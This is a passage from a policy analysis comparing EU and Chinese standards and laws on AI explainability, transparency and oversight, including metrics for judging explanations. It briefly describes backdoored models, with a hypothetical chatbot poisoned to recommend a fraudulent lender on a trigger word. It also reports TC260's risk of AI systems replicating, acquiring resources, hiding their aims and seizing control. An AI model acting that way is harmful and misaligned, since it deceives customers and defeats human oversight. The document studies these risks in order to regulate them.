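None of the five is a published standard, but the wording of the enquiry drafts may matter more than usual. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and to deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If they do this for the 18229 series, a weak clause on interpretation could end up in the first edition even if many commenters object to it.

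**Part 1, logging.** A public sample of the May 2026 draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains the definitions and the first requirements. Systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life cycle. The logs are for identifying risky situations and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and letting deployers watch its operation. Events include changes in input values, accuracy, security status and data quality.

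For the purposes of the Act's article on logging, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. An account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the bank's case, a log could meet this definition without showing why the score was 40. It would be enough to show that the approved version of the network scored a loan application from an adult customer, which is what the vendor sold it to do.

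Logs can still make an explanation possible later. If the bank keeps the inputs and the version number, an analyst can rerun the application with a different postcode. In the draft's contents list, input data has its own heading only under remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). CEN ties the level of traceability to the hazards the provider identifies, so whether a lender must keep enough data to repeat a decision may depend on those hazards. If a harm is irreversible, for example, the provider has to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

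Part 2, on transparency, should spell out what Article 13 requires. According to StandICT.eu, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector, mainly for organisations that place systems on the market. VDE still described it as a draft on 3 November 2026. DIN planned the German edition for January 2027, under the part's old title. DIN dates its editions about a month ahead (the draft of Part 3 is dated September 2026 but appeared on 7 August), so public comment may begin around the turn of the year.

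The scope statement does not settle whether providers will have to explain individual outputs. The committee could require them to disclose certain items from ISO/IEC 12792, the classification of transparency information that CEN has adopted. It could also require them to test whether deployers interpret outputs correctly. Disclosures would be easier to audit, but testing deployers would come closer to what Article 13 requires.

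BSI opened the British draft of Part 3, which covers human oversight, for comment on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and DIN followed a week later. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) follows Article 14 closely. It sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has headings for reaction times, overload, and situations where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. Clause 5.7 treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions and adds the transition to a safe state.

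Clause 5.5 concerns automation bias, with one subclause on awareness and another on testing. The testing subclause could be the more important, because a warning in a manual is easy to write and easy to ignore. The contents list does not describe the test, but in a simple version, a vendor could give loan officers old files from people who repaid their loans. The officers might refuse 15% of them without a score, and 45% when the screen shows a score that is wrongly low. The difference of 30 percentage points measures how far a bad score misleads them.

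The vendor could then add a chart that shows what influenced each score and repeat the test. If wrongful refusals fall to 25%, the chart helps officers doubt the network. If they rise to 55%, the chart has made bad scores more persuasive. Such a test would give the European view firm evidence, although officers working to a daily target at a bank may behave differently from those in a vendor's trial. It would also reveal little about why the network produces bad scores.

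Clause 5.6, on the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, has subclauses on interpretation support and on training material, both for "designated persons". The headings don't specify whether support means a tool that identifies the causes of an output or a short guide to the scale of scores, or whether anyone has to check that a tool is faithful to the model. Clauses 5.5 and 5.6 together fit on pages 21 and 22 of the draft, which leaves little room for detailed methods. No heading in the document mentions people affected by decisions, which is consistent with the absence of Article 86 from the Commission's request.

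### ETSI's specification on explicability

ETSI has already published a Technical Specification on the subject. It is the third recognised European standards organisation, alongside CEN and CENELEC, and works mainly on telecommunications. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), numbered TS 104 224, is free to download. ETSI prefers "explicability" as better British English but treats it as interchangeable with "explainability".

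ETSI defines explicability as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood", and sums it up with the instruction given to schoolchildren in mathematics, "show your working". The mandatory requirements are more modest. For what ETSI calls static explicability, the documentation must identify:

- the purpose of the system and the role of AI in it, in terms a layperson can understand
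- the source of each set of data, and how someone verifies that it is authentic
- the role of each data source in the system
- who is liable for correcting errors and maintaining each element

ETSI strongly recommends documenting how the designers judged data quality, including bias, but does not make it mandatory.

ETSI describes run-time explicability as a service that collects evidence while a system is operating. The evidence covers the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it, so that people can later judge whether the action was valid. The documentation must state which events the system logs, and each record must be sufficient to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends that records include the time, software versions, hardware and data involved. Because a full record of every decision could overload a fast system, ETSI aims instead to make the rationale for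 a decision clear. It does not specify how to establish that rationale.

Designers must also publish the accuracy they expect. ETSI recommends precision and recall, and illustrates them with a program that looks for dogs in a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats. The program labels eight animals as dogs and is right about five. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%. These figures would help a user decide how far to trust the program, as the European view recommends, but they do not show which features it uses to recognise dogs, such as their ears or the lawn behind them.

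The specification does discuss techniques that could help, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network to the parts of the input that contributed to it. It notes that such methods have exposed models relying on spurious patterns in their data. But ETSI presents these techniques as complementary research and does not require any of them, so the bank's vendor could provide all the mandatory documentation without discovering the influence of postcodes.

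The specification also has no special legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, which must take ETSI's work into account only where appropriate. For now, TS 104 224 is useful mainly as an example of how a European committee turned a broad definition of explicability into items a company can document.

### When the duties begin to apply

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

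If a type and model of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly. The vendor could therefore keep selling the same network to new banks. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It may have little practical effect yet, since it covers high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Read literally, the exception for older systems also exempts a bank from Article 86 if its network was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a refused applicant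 who wants to know why may do better to rely on the GDPR.

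## The Chinese approach through supervision and measurement

A loan applicant in China can also demand an explanation from the bank that refused her, but Chinese regulators and standards committees mostly treat opaque AI as a hazard to the public. They hold that the authorities should know what AI services do, providers should tell users what they are dealing with, and laboratories should learn to measure AI as they already measure other products.

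### Opacity as a public risk

Some harms become visible only across many decisions. Suppose ten banks in one province buy the same neural network, which has learned to rely on postcodes. Each refusal letter cites the applicant's debts and looks plausible. But together the banks refuse 60% of applicants from one poor district, compared with 25% of people with similar incomes and debts elsewhere. Shops in the district close for lack of credit and more borrowers default, which seems to confirm the network's low scores. An applicant sees only her own letter and each bank has only its own records, but a financial regulator could discover the pattern by comparing the records of all ten banks.

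*数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) takes this wider view in a study of explainability risks in digital finance. It describes harms to financial stability, social inclusion, legal oversight and technical security. It traces the risk to complex algorithms, hidden bias in the data, a mismatch between what modellers optimise and what regulators need explained, and updates that invalidate earlier explanations. If a vendor retrains its network in March, an explanation method that passed its tests in January may no longer describe the model in use. An applicant cannot know this, so someone else has to keep checking. Zhang and colleagues recommend audits by several parties, common standards and clear rules on responsibility, as well as better engineering and data management.

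Accidents are another reason for supervision. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), an article from the Communist Party's Central Party School on safety baselines for AI, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for the kind of disaster AI policy should prevent. Weng makes transparency one of three baselines, partly because responsibility is hard to assign after an accident with an opaque system. The transparency Weng proposes covers algorithms, human-machine interaction and data flows.

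Other products already work this way. People who buy a pressure cooker don't study its valve, but rely on a laboratory that has tested it and an authority that can take the cooker off the market. Supervision of AI could likewise protect people who would never read an explanation. An authority can also employ specialists and see documents that a company would not publish. This access matters because companies have grounds for resisting disclosure. Wan and Peng (2024), in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization*, note that demands for transparency in Chinese courts are met with defences based on privacy, personal information rights and trade secrets.

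The approach depends on what the authority looks for. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a supplementary role. An authority that looks mainly for forbidden content may never check for discrimination, for example by comparing loan refusals by district.

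### Duties and encouragement in Chinese law

In the legal article *揭开“算法的面纱”* ("Lifting the 'Veil of Algorithms'"), Liu (2023) distinguishes three ways of explaining algorithms, all of which Chinese law uses: telling the person concerned, disclosing information to the public and reporting to the authorities.

Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, an organisation that uses personal information to make automated decisions must ensure that the decision-making is transparent and the results are fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can require the organisation to explain it, and can refuse it if it was made solely by automated means. Under Article 55, the organisation must assess the impact on personal information before it starts using automated decisions.

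This right is broader in one respect than the one in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, because it does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. However, the law does not specify how deep the explanation must go. Its verb, *shuoming* (说明), means to give an account of something, whereas the technical term for explainability is *kejieshixing* (可解释性). If a bank tells the applicant about her debts when the network actually relied on her postcode, it has given an account of its decision, but the law leaves open whether that account is enough.

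The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms cover online services that select, rank or push content to users, such as shopping apps and video feeds. Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that the service uses such an algorithm, and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Article 17 requires them to let users switch off recommendations based on personal characteristics, and to provide an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests.

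Article 12 only encourages providers to make their rules for searching, ranking and displaying content more transparent and explainable. A video platform can comply with Article 16 by publishing that it ranks videos by how long it expects each user to watch them. This is a "main operating mechanism" in the ordinary sense, but it does not show what the network has learned about the user or how it predicts viewing time.

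The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to improve transparency and to disclose which users, occasions and purposes their services suit. When an authority inspects a service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain on request the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and the mechanism of its algorithm, and to give the authority any technical and data support it needs. This is potentially the deepest of the duties because an inspector can ask follow-up questions, but it does not require the provider to have investigated what its model learned.

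| Provision | Who receives the information | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Affected person | Explanation of an automated decision with major effects | Duty, on request |
| 2022 provisions, Article 12 | Users | More explainable rules for search, ranking and display | Encouragement |
| 2022 provisions, Article 16 | Users and the public | Use of an algorithm, its principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Duty |
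| 2023 measures, Article 10 | Public | Suitable users, occasions and purposes | Duty |
| 2023 measures, Article 19 | Authorities | Training data, labelling rules and algorithm mechanism | Duty, during inspections |

The duties leave many details to standards. Wan and Peng argue that algorithmic transparency has been hard to enforce in China because it lacks clear standards, and that standardisation could make the legal right something that courts and companies can apply. For example, a standard could specify that an explanation of a loan refusal must name the inputs that, if different, would have changed the result.

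### What the generative AI standard makes providers disclose

The national standard for generative AI services is more modest. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. SAMR, the State Administration for Market Regulation, oversees product quality and competition. Universities, state institutes and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the text. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the filing and assessment of services that could influence public opinion.

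Clause 6.2 of the published text, which is available in English translation, concerns "service transparency". A provider with a website or app must disclose on its homepage, or somewhere equally prominent, the people, situations and uses for which the service is suitable. It must also tell users about:

- the service's limitations
- its models, algorithms and other components, in summary form
- the personal information it collects, and why

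A provider that offers the service through a programming interface must put the same information in the documentation. The provider "should" also disclose the foundation model (a large general model) on which it built the service, but this is only a recommendation, and the assessment method treats it as optional.

Suppose the bank puts a chatbot on its website to advise people about loans. The homepage could state that the chatbot is for adults considering a personal loan, that it sometimes gets interest rates wrong, that it combines a language model with a content filter, and that it stores the customer's stated income to tailor its answers. These facts would help a customer decide how far to rely on the chatbot. But if it advises her not to apply, clause 6.2 gives her no right to learn why. The standard has no clause on explainability, and its seven definitions include neither explainability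 nor transparency.

The standard is more exact about things that an inspector can count. Users must have a convenient way to stop the provider from training its models on what they type, and the standard gives the example of an option they can reach in no more than four clicks. It does not specify in comparable detail how much the "summary information" about a model must contain, so a single paragraph naming the model and describing its general purpose might be enough.

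One requirement does concern hidden features of the model. Under clause 5.1, providers must regularly inspect it for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. For example, someone might have tampered with the chatbot's training data so that it recommends a fraudulent lender whenever a customer mentions a certain street. Ordinary test questions would be unlikely to include the street. SAMR and SAC suggest ways to remove a backdoor, such as further training, but let the provider choose how to look for one. An inspection could therefore examine the model's internal activity, or consist only of trying many possible triggers.

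The standard also lists nine types of discriminatory content, including discrimination by region, gender, age and health. A chatbot could avoid all such content and still recommend more expensive loans to people from poor districts. Each answer would look reasonable by itself, and the pattern would show only when someone compared the answers given to many customers. The bank's scoring network probably falls outside the standard, because it produces a number for the bank's staff and does not generate content for the public.

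### Other national standards

GB/T 41867-2022 defines AI terms that other Chinese standards use. For instance, SAMR and SAC take their definition of a classification model from it. A definition in a vocabulary standard creates no obligation until another standard or a rule uses the term in a requirement, and GB/T 45654 does not use "explainability" in one.

GB/T 42888-2023 covers how to assess the security of machine learning algorithms. ChineseStandard.net lists it as valid (*Information security technology*, 2023). The Sichuan cybersecurity association, 四川省网络空间安全协会 (2025), has drafted its own specification for assessing AI algorithms, consistent with GB/T 41867, GB/T 42888 and GB/T 45225-2025, a newer national standard on evaluating deep learning algorithms.

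According to its drafting note, the Sichuan specification has chapters on assessing generative AI and discriminative AI (models that sort inputs into categories, as the bank's network does). It also has a chapter on testing with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model go wrong. A tester might find that the network approves an applicant who declares an income of 8,001 yuan a month but refuses the same person at 8,000. This would show that the network is fragile and that income affects its decision on this applicant, but not why the decision changes at that point.

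The contents list of GB/T 45288.2-2025, the standard for evaluating large models, divides the metrics into two groups, one for the model's ability to understand and one for its ability to generate (SAMR and SAC, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法*, 2025). A model could do well on both and be no easier for people to understand.

The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, has more legal force because it is mandatory. It took effect in September 2025 and covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers add an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, and an implicit label in the file's metadata, which identifies the service that produced it. If the bank's chatbot writes a leaflet about loans, readers can tell from the labels that a machine wrote it, and the labels help an authority trace it to the bank, but they don't include the reasons for the leaflet's recommendations.

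China has thus set binding standards on the origin of AI content before the reasons for AI decisions. One possible reason is that an inspector can open a file and see whether it has a label, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for an explanation. Labels also help the authorities control false and forbidden content, which is their main concern. The industry ministry's 2024 plan for AI standards includes explainability, so committees may still write more demanding clauses.

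### TC260's framework on internal structure and reasoning

The cybersecurity committee, TC260, has come closer to addressing what happens inside a model. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists poor explainability first among the risks from models and algorithms. Deep learning systems have complex internal workings, and their "black-box or grey-box inference process" makes their outputs hard to predict or trace. People then struggle to correct errors quickly or establish who is accountable, problems that concern engineers and investigators more than a refused applicant.

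As a countermeasure, TC260 recommends constantly improving explainability and predictability to provide "clear explanation for the internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces, and output results". The explanation should accurately reflect how the system produces its outcomes.

TC260's recommendation differs significantly from ISO/IEC's TS 6254 in requiring accuracy. The bank's letter about debts could pass as a justification under TS 6254, but it would not meet TC260's recommendation, because the network relied on the postcode. In the terms of alignment research, TC260 recommends faithful explanations, at least in principle.

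In practice, the recommendation is weak because the framework is not binding and calls for constant improvement without setting a level that companies must reach. TC260 does not say how to check that an explanation is accurate. Developers are best placed to examine a model, but the ten guidelines for them cover matters such as bias, version control and test reports, and do not mention explaining the model's internal structure. Service providers should "prepare explanatory plans" when AI decisions have a significant impact, but a bank could meet this guideline by writing a script for its call centre.

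The framework also lists explainability as a research topic, to be studied from the perspectives of machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. The committee seems to have seen accurate explanations of internal reasoning as a goal that engineers could not yet reach for every system.

A table at the end pairs each risk with countermeasures. TC260 pairs the recommendation on explaining internal structure with poor explainability and with unreliable output, such as false statements that a model presents as fact, but not with the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable. TC260 describes that risk as including systems that acquire resources, replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans. Its countermeasure is emergency management and control in key sectors. But an emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and a system that hides its aims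 may give no warning in its outputs. An accurate account of the system's reasoning could help more with this risk than with any other in the table.

Another recommendation is for users in key sectors, such as government departments and organisations that affect public health, to record when staff reject an AI decision and to analyse the differences. This lets them learn about an opaque system without explaining it. For example, a hospital might find that its doctors overrule a diagnostic tool for 5% of adults but 40% of small children. It would then have grounds to stop using the tool for children, even if nobody knew why it performed badly.

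### What changed in version 2.0

The committee and China's national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a blog post, lists explainability among the framework's technical measures, alongside adversarial training, watermarking and kill switches. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the most significant changes are a finer classification of risks, with a new category for wider effects on society and the environment, and a system for grading risks. The system has five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on the application scenario, the AI system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The committee also rearranged the safety guidelines by life-cycle stage, where version 1.0 had arranged them by type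 of organisation.

A new appendix sets out principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer report that it puts human control first, with people keeping final authority over decisions. They also report that the framework proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures would let people stop a system even if they did not understand it.

The grades could still become important for explainability. Under the framework, each sector's regulators are to adapt the grades to their own field. A regulator could accept a short public summary from a low-risk film recommender but require tested explanations from a system that allocates hospital beds across a province. Ten days after the framework's release, the committee invited organisations to help draft a national standard for the grading.

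Version 2.0 is no more binding than version 1.0, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does. They point out that the committee drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement version 1.0 four months after publishing it, and that standards on labelling were in force within another nine months.

### The 2026 guideline on measuring AI

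In May 2026, SAMR and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued a guideline on AI metrology. Metrology is the science of measurement. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists the guideline's six areas: foundational support, general technology, core technology, technical standards for metrology, measurement services, and the use of AI in metrology itself.

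Metrology makes the scales in a shop reliable. An inspector checks them with a reference weight, which a laboratory has compared with a more accurate weight, and so on up to the national standard for the kilogram. Each comparison has a known margin of error. Because of this chain, a kilogram of rice is the same in Chengdu and Harbin, and customers get what they paid for without needing to know about metrology.

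AI has little that resembles this chain. Two laboratories can report accuracies of 88% and 93% for the same lending network only because they tested it on different sets of applicants. *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (Dai, 2026), a news report on the two agencies' plan, reports that the guideline provides for standard reference datasets, test datasets and new measuring equipment. If both laboratories used the same reference applicants, a buyer could learn something about the network or the laboratory's work from a difference between their results.

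According to Dai, the guideline also addresses black-box algorithms and poor explainability through planned research on key technologies, including the monitoring and characterisation of AI systems' internal states. The broader aim, in the English wording of *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026), is to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable". Both accounts present the work on internal states as research, and neither mentions a duty on companies to explain their models or have explanations verified.

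Even as a research task, this is unusual for a government measurement plan because it covers the inside of the system as well as its results. How much of the inside it covers depends on what the agencies mean by "internal state". In a neural network, the term most naturally refers to the activations. It could also refer to memory use or the condition of the hardware, but measuring these would do little to explain how a black-box system works.

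Suppose researchers monitor the activations of the bank's network and find a pattern that appears in 80% of refusals but only 10% of approvals. They have characterised an internal state associated with refusals. The pattern might cause the refusals, or it might be a by-product of another calculation that does. To find out, they would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the decisions change. Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to identify internal mechanisms, relies on interventions of this kind, but researchers could monitor and characterise internal states without them.

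Metrology could make such research more reliable. Suppose two laboratories want to know how much the network depends on postcodes. One gives every applicant the postcode of an average district and finds that 12% of the decisions change. The other shuffles the postcodes among the applicants and finds that 7% change. Both may have worked correctly, because they measured different quantities under the same name. A measurement standard could define the quantity, fix the procedure and require each laboratory to state its margin of error.

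Researchers would also need an equivalent of the reference weight. They could build a small network in which, by design, the postcode decides exactly 10% of cases, and see whether a method gives the right figure. A method that gives 3% is unfit for use. One that gives 10% has passed a useful test, but it may still fail on a large network that learned its own way of using postcodes, whereas a scale that weighs steel correctly will also weigh rice correctly.

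Much of the guideline concerns how well AI performs in particular uses. It covers 14 sectors, including manufacturing, transport and health care. Dai gives the reliability of diagnostic algorithms as an example of what researchers should learn to measure. SAMR plans to set up research and application centres, beginning with pilot projects in fields such as health care and market supervision.

Measuring performance may not be enough for medical diagnosis. An algorithm might correctly identify 95% of tumours in a reference dataset partly because the hospital that treated most of the cancer patients stamped its scans in one corner. If every scan in the dataset came from hospitals with the same habits, the score would be accurate, repeatable and traceable, but it would still mislead a hospital that does not use the stamp. Researchers could expose the problem by adding unstamped scans, but they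 would have to think of doing so. A reliable way of measuring the algorithm's internal states might reveal the problem even if nobody suspected the stamp.

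## Which measures of a good explanation the standards endorse

It is disputed whether the quality of an explanation can be measured well enough for a standard to set a pass mark. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), a paper on metrics for explainable AI (XAI), argues that auditors need measures of quality because without them any explanation is acceptable. But researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that adjust and explain their own behaviour, found no unified standard for evaluating explanations.

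Most of the proposed measures test how well an explanation matches the model's outputs (agreement), whether changing the cause it names changes the output (intervention), or what people can do with it (human use).

### Agreement, intervention and human use

An explanation usually implies predictions. If a bank explains that its model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, people can work out what the model should do with each application and compare that with what it did:

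- **Agreement** = cases in which the explanation leads to the model's actual decision ÷ all cases tested

ISO/IEC calls this behavioural accuracy. The March 2025 draft of TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, defines it as the "adequacy" between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. The definition has no formula, and the fraction above is the simplest reading of it. If the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree that imitates a neural network, researchers call the same fraction surrogate fidelity. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report from the US measurement institute NIST, says researchers calculate it by treating the system's outputs as the correct answers and marking the explanation against them.

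The fraction means little without a baseline. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants, the explanation "it refuses everyone" achieves 90% agreement.

An intervention test reruns the model after changing one thing:

- **Effect of a cause** = decisions that change when only that cause changes ÷ all decisions tested

For a model that produces scores, the average change in the score replaces the fraction. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues describe, Samek and colleagues took the pixels that a map marked as most important to an image classifier, deleted them step by step, and measured how much the classifier's score changed. Wachter and colleagues used a related measure for counterfactual explanations, which describe a different input that would have changed the decision. They measured how far that input was from the original. Smaller changes are easier to act on, so advice to earn €500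 more is more useful to an applicant than advice to earn €50,000 more.

Measures of human use require experiments with people:

- **Simulatability** = cases in which people correctly predict the model's output ÷ cases they see
- **Task performance** = people's accuracy with the explanation − their accuracy without it
- **Calibrated reliance** = share of the model's correct outputs that people accept − share of its wrong outputs that they accept

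Calibrated reliance, the least familiar of these, is how much more often people accept a system's correct recommendations than its wrong ones. Suppose loan officers accept 90% of a network's correct recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. After the vendor adds a persuasive chart, they accept 98% of the correct recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. They trust the network more, but the difference has fallen to 28 points because they have become worse at noticing its mistakes.

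### How an explanation can score 95% and name no cause

Suppose a credit model, simpler than the bank's network, decides by postcode alone. Of 1,000 applicants, it approves all 600 from some districts and refuses all 400 from others. The vendor studies the results and explains that the model approves people who earn at least €30,000 a year. Of the approved applicants, 570 earn that much, and 380 of the refused applicants earn less. The explanation correctly predicts the model's decision in 570 + 380 = 950 cases, so its behavioural accuracy is 95%.

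An analyst then moves every applicant's income to the other side of €30,000 and leaves the postcodes unchanged. None of the 1,000 decisions changes, so income has no effect on them. When she restores the incomes and swaps the approved and refused postcodes, all 1,000 decisions change. The explanation therefore doesn't identify a cause of the decisions. It scored well only because richer people tend to live in the approved districts.

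A higher pass mark would not solve the problem. A 99% pass mark would reject this explanation, but the same explanation would score 100% in a more segregated city where everyone in the approved districts earned over €30,000 and nobody in the refused districts did. Phillips and colleagues cite research that also concluded that an explanation may mimic a model's predictions but still be inaccurate and mislead users.

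The income explanation would also do well on simulatability, since loan officers who applied it would correctly predict 950 of the 1,000 decisions. It would do badly on a harder version of the test, which Hase and Bansal call counterfactual simulation. In this version, people see an input and the model's output, and must predict the output after a particular change to the input. Officers asked what would happen if a refused applicant's income rose from €28,000 to €35,000 would expect an approval, and they would be wrong every time.

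Agreement is still useful for some purposes. A regulator who wants to forecast next month's refusals could use the income rule, as long as incomes and postcodes stay linked. If a new housing estate brings well-paid people into a refused district, the forecast will fail.

Intervention tests can also mislead. Suppose another model refuses anyone who has high debts or lives in certain districts, and an applicant meets both conditions. If the analyst lowers only her debts or changes only her postcode, the model still refuses her. This would suggest that neither matters, although each was enough for a refusal. The analyst has to change both together to see their effect, and a model with 50 inputs has more than a quadrillion combinations of inputs to change.

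### What the documents name and require

The draft of TS 6254 defines 30 terms, including behavioural accuracy and simulatability, the two measures on which the income explanation scores 95%. It does not define faithfulness or any measure of intervention. Clause 9 has a heading for ablation (removing part of a system), but presents it as a way to analyse a system, not to check an explanation.

Clause 7.4.2 of ISO/IEC TS 6254, "Evaluation of the explainability component", is the most likely place for advice on measures. ISO/IEC's contents list shows that it takes up about two pages of the published edition, but the free sample includes only its heading. The clause may well recommend intervention tests. Any threshold it suggests would not be binding, because TS 6254 is only guidance.

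The European drafts pay most attention to human use. The contents of prEN 18229-3, as listed by DIN, include a test for automation bias, which a vendor could carry out by measuring calibrated reliance. No heading in that draft mentions a threshold, and the scope statement of prEN 18229-2, on transparency, does not mention measures.

The AI Act gives more support to accuracy of decisions. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes how the EU is putting the accuracy requirement into practice through harmonised standards and a separate provision for benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical reports on accuracy in computer vision and language tasks are also in preparation. Articles 13 and 14 have no provision of their own for benchmarks.

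ETSI requires designers to publish accuracy figures, but these also measure decisions rather than explanations. An annex to ETSI's specification adds up "trust values" for the parts of an AI system but leaves the metrics for those values to further study.

In China, neither GB/T 45654 nor TC260's framework includes a measure of explanation quality, although the framework's call for accurate explanations would rule out the income explanation. Financial regulators have made stronger demands for explainability. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 guidance that calls for explainable and auditable models in banking and insurance, and a 2024 rule that requires institutions to review a model's explainability before using it. They also report a lack of authoritative criteria for evaluating explanation methods, which leaves each institution to choose its own method. The 2026 guideline on AI metrology could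 eventually provide such criteria.

Germany's DIN SPEC 92001-3, *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2023), has a more detailed list of qualities. Its table of contents has headings for fidelity and accuracy, stability and consistency, psychological appropriateness, conceptual alignment, variety and completeness, as well as one for the validation of explanations. The headings do not define these terms, but fidelity usually means agreement with the model, and psychological appropriateness suggests human use. The scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC 92001-3* describes the document as a guide that contains no implementation requirements but can serve as a basis for writing them.

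A newer German document, DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), has headings on what information to provide, why, to whom, how and when. None of its headings concerns measuring whether an explanation is correct.

The NIST report is not a standard, but it draws the clearest line between an explanation that people understand and one that is true. Phillips and colleagues propose four principles:

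- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

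The income explanation satisfies the first two principles but fails on explanation accuracy. A justification in the sense of TS 6254 also fails on accuracy when it cites something that did not affect the decision. NIST's principle still allows simplification, since an expert may need every detail while a customer may need only the main point. Partly for this reason, Phillips and colleagues allow flexibility in how people measure explanation accuracy and set no threshold. In 2021 they described the metrics as still under development.

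| Document | Agreement | Intervention | Human use | Threshold for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 6254 (draft definitions, contents list) | Defines behavioural accuracy | No defined measure | Defines simulatability | None in the public text |
| prEN 18229-3 (contents list) | No heading | No heading | Heading on tests for automation bias | None in the headings |
| ETSI TS 104 224 (published text) | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | None |
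| GB/T 45654 (published text) | None | None | None | None |
| TC260 framework, version 1.0 (published text) | Recommends accurate explanations, without a measure | None | None | None |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 (contents list) | Heading on fidelity and accuracy | No heading | Heading on psychological appropriateness | No requirements, according to its scope |
| NIST principles (published text) | Describes tests | Describes tests | Describes tests | None |

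### How reliable post-hoc explanations are

Committees have good reason to be cautious, because common methods can give different explanations of the same decision. Zhang and colleagues report a study of credit risk that compared two methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP calculates Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each and fits a simple model to the results. For the same refused loan, SHAP identified the borrower's debt-to-income ratio as the main reason, while LIME gave more weight to the age of the business.

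The study also used each method's explanations to sort the cases into groups with similar risk factors. Agreement between the two groupings was usually between 0.5 and 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues class as low to moderate because it is under 0.7. The reason a business receives may therefore depend heavily on which tool the lender uses.

SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. SHAP compares an application with a reference case, whereas LIME describes how the model behaves on similar applications. But a lender could run both and send the applicant whichever reason is easier to defend. A standard could prevent this by requiring the lender to choose a method in advance or report both results.

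Poor training data can make explanations less stable too. In another study that Zhang and colleagues cite, the training data contained too many people with high incomes. The consistency of the SHAP explanations fell by 18%, and the model also became less fair, overestimating the default risk of people with low incomes by 12.7%.

Researchers have also tested saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to the result. In a randomisation test, they change what a network has learned, for example by scrambling its weights, and compare the maps from before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot be showing what the network learned. When Adebayo and colleagues ran such tests in 2018, some popular methods failed. Sixt and colleagues later scrambled only the middle layers of networks. Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network in some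 way, which is a weak guarantee but a useful minimum.

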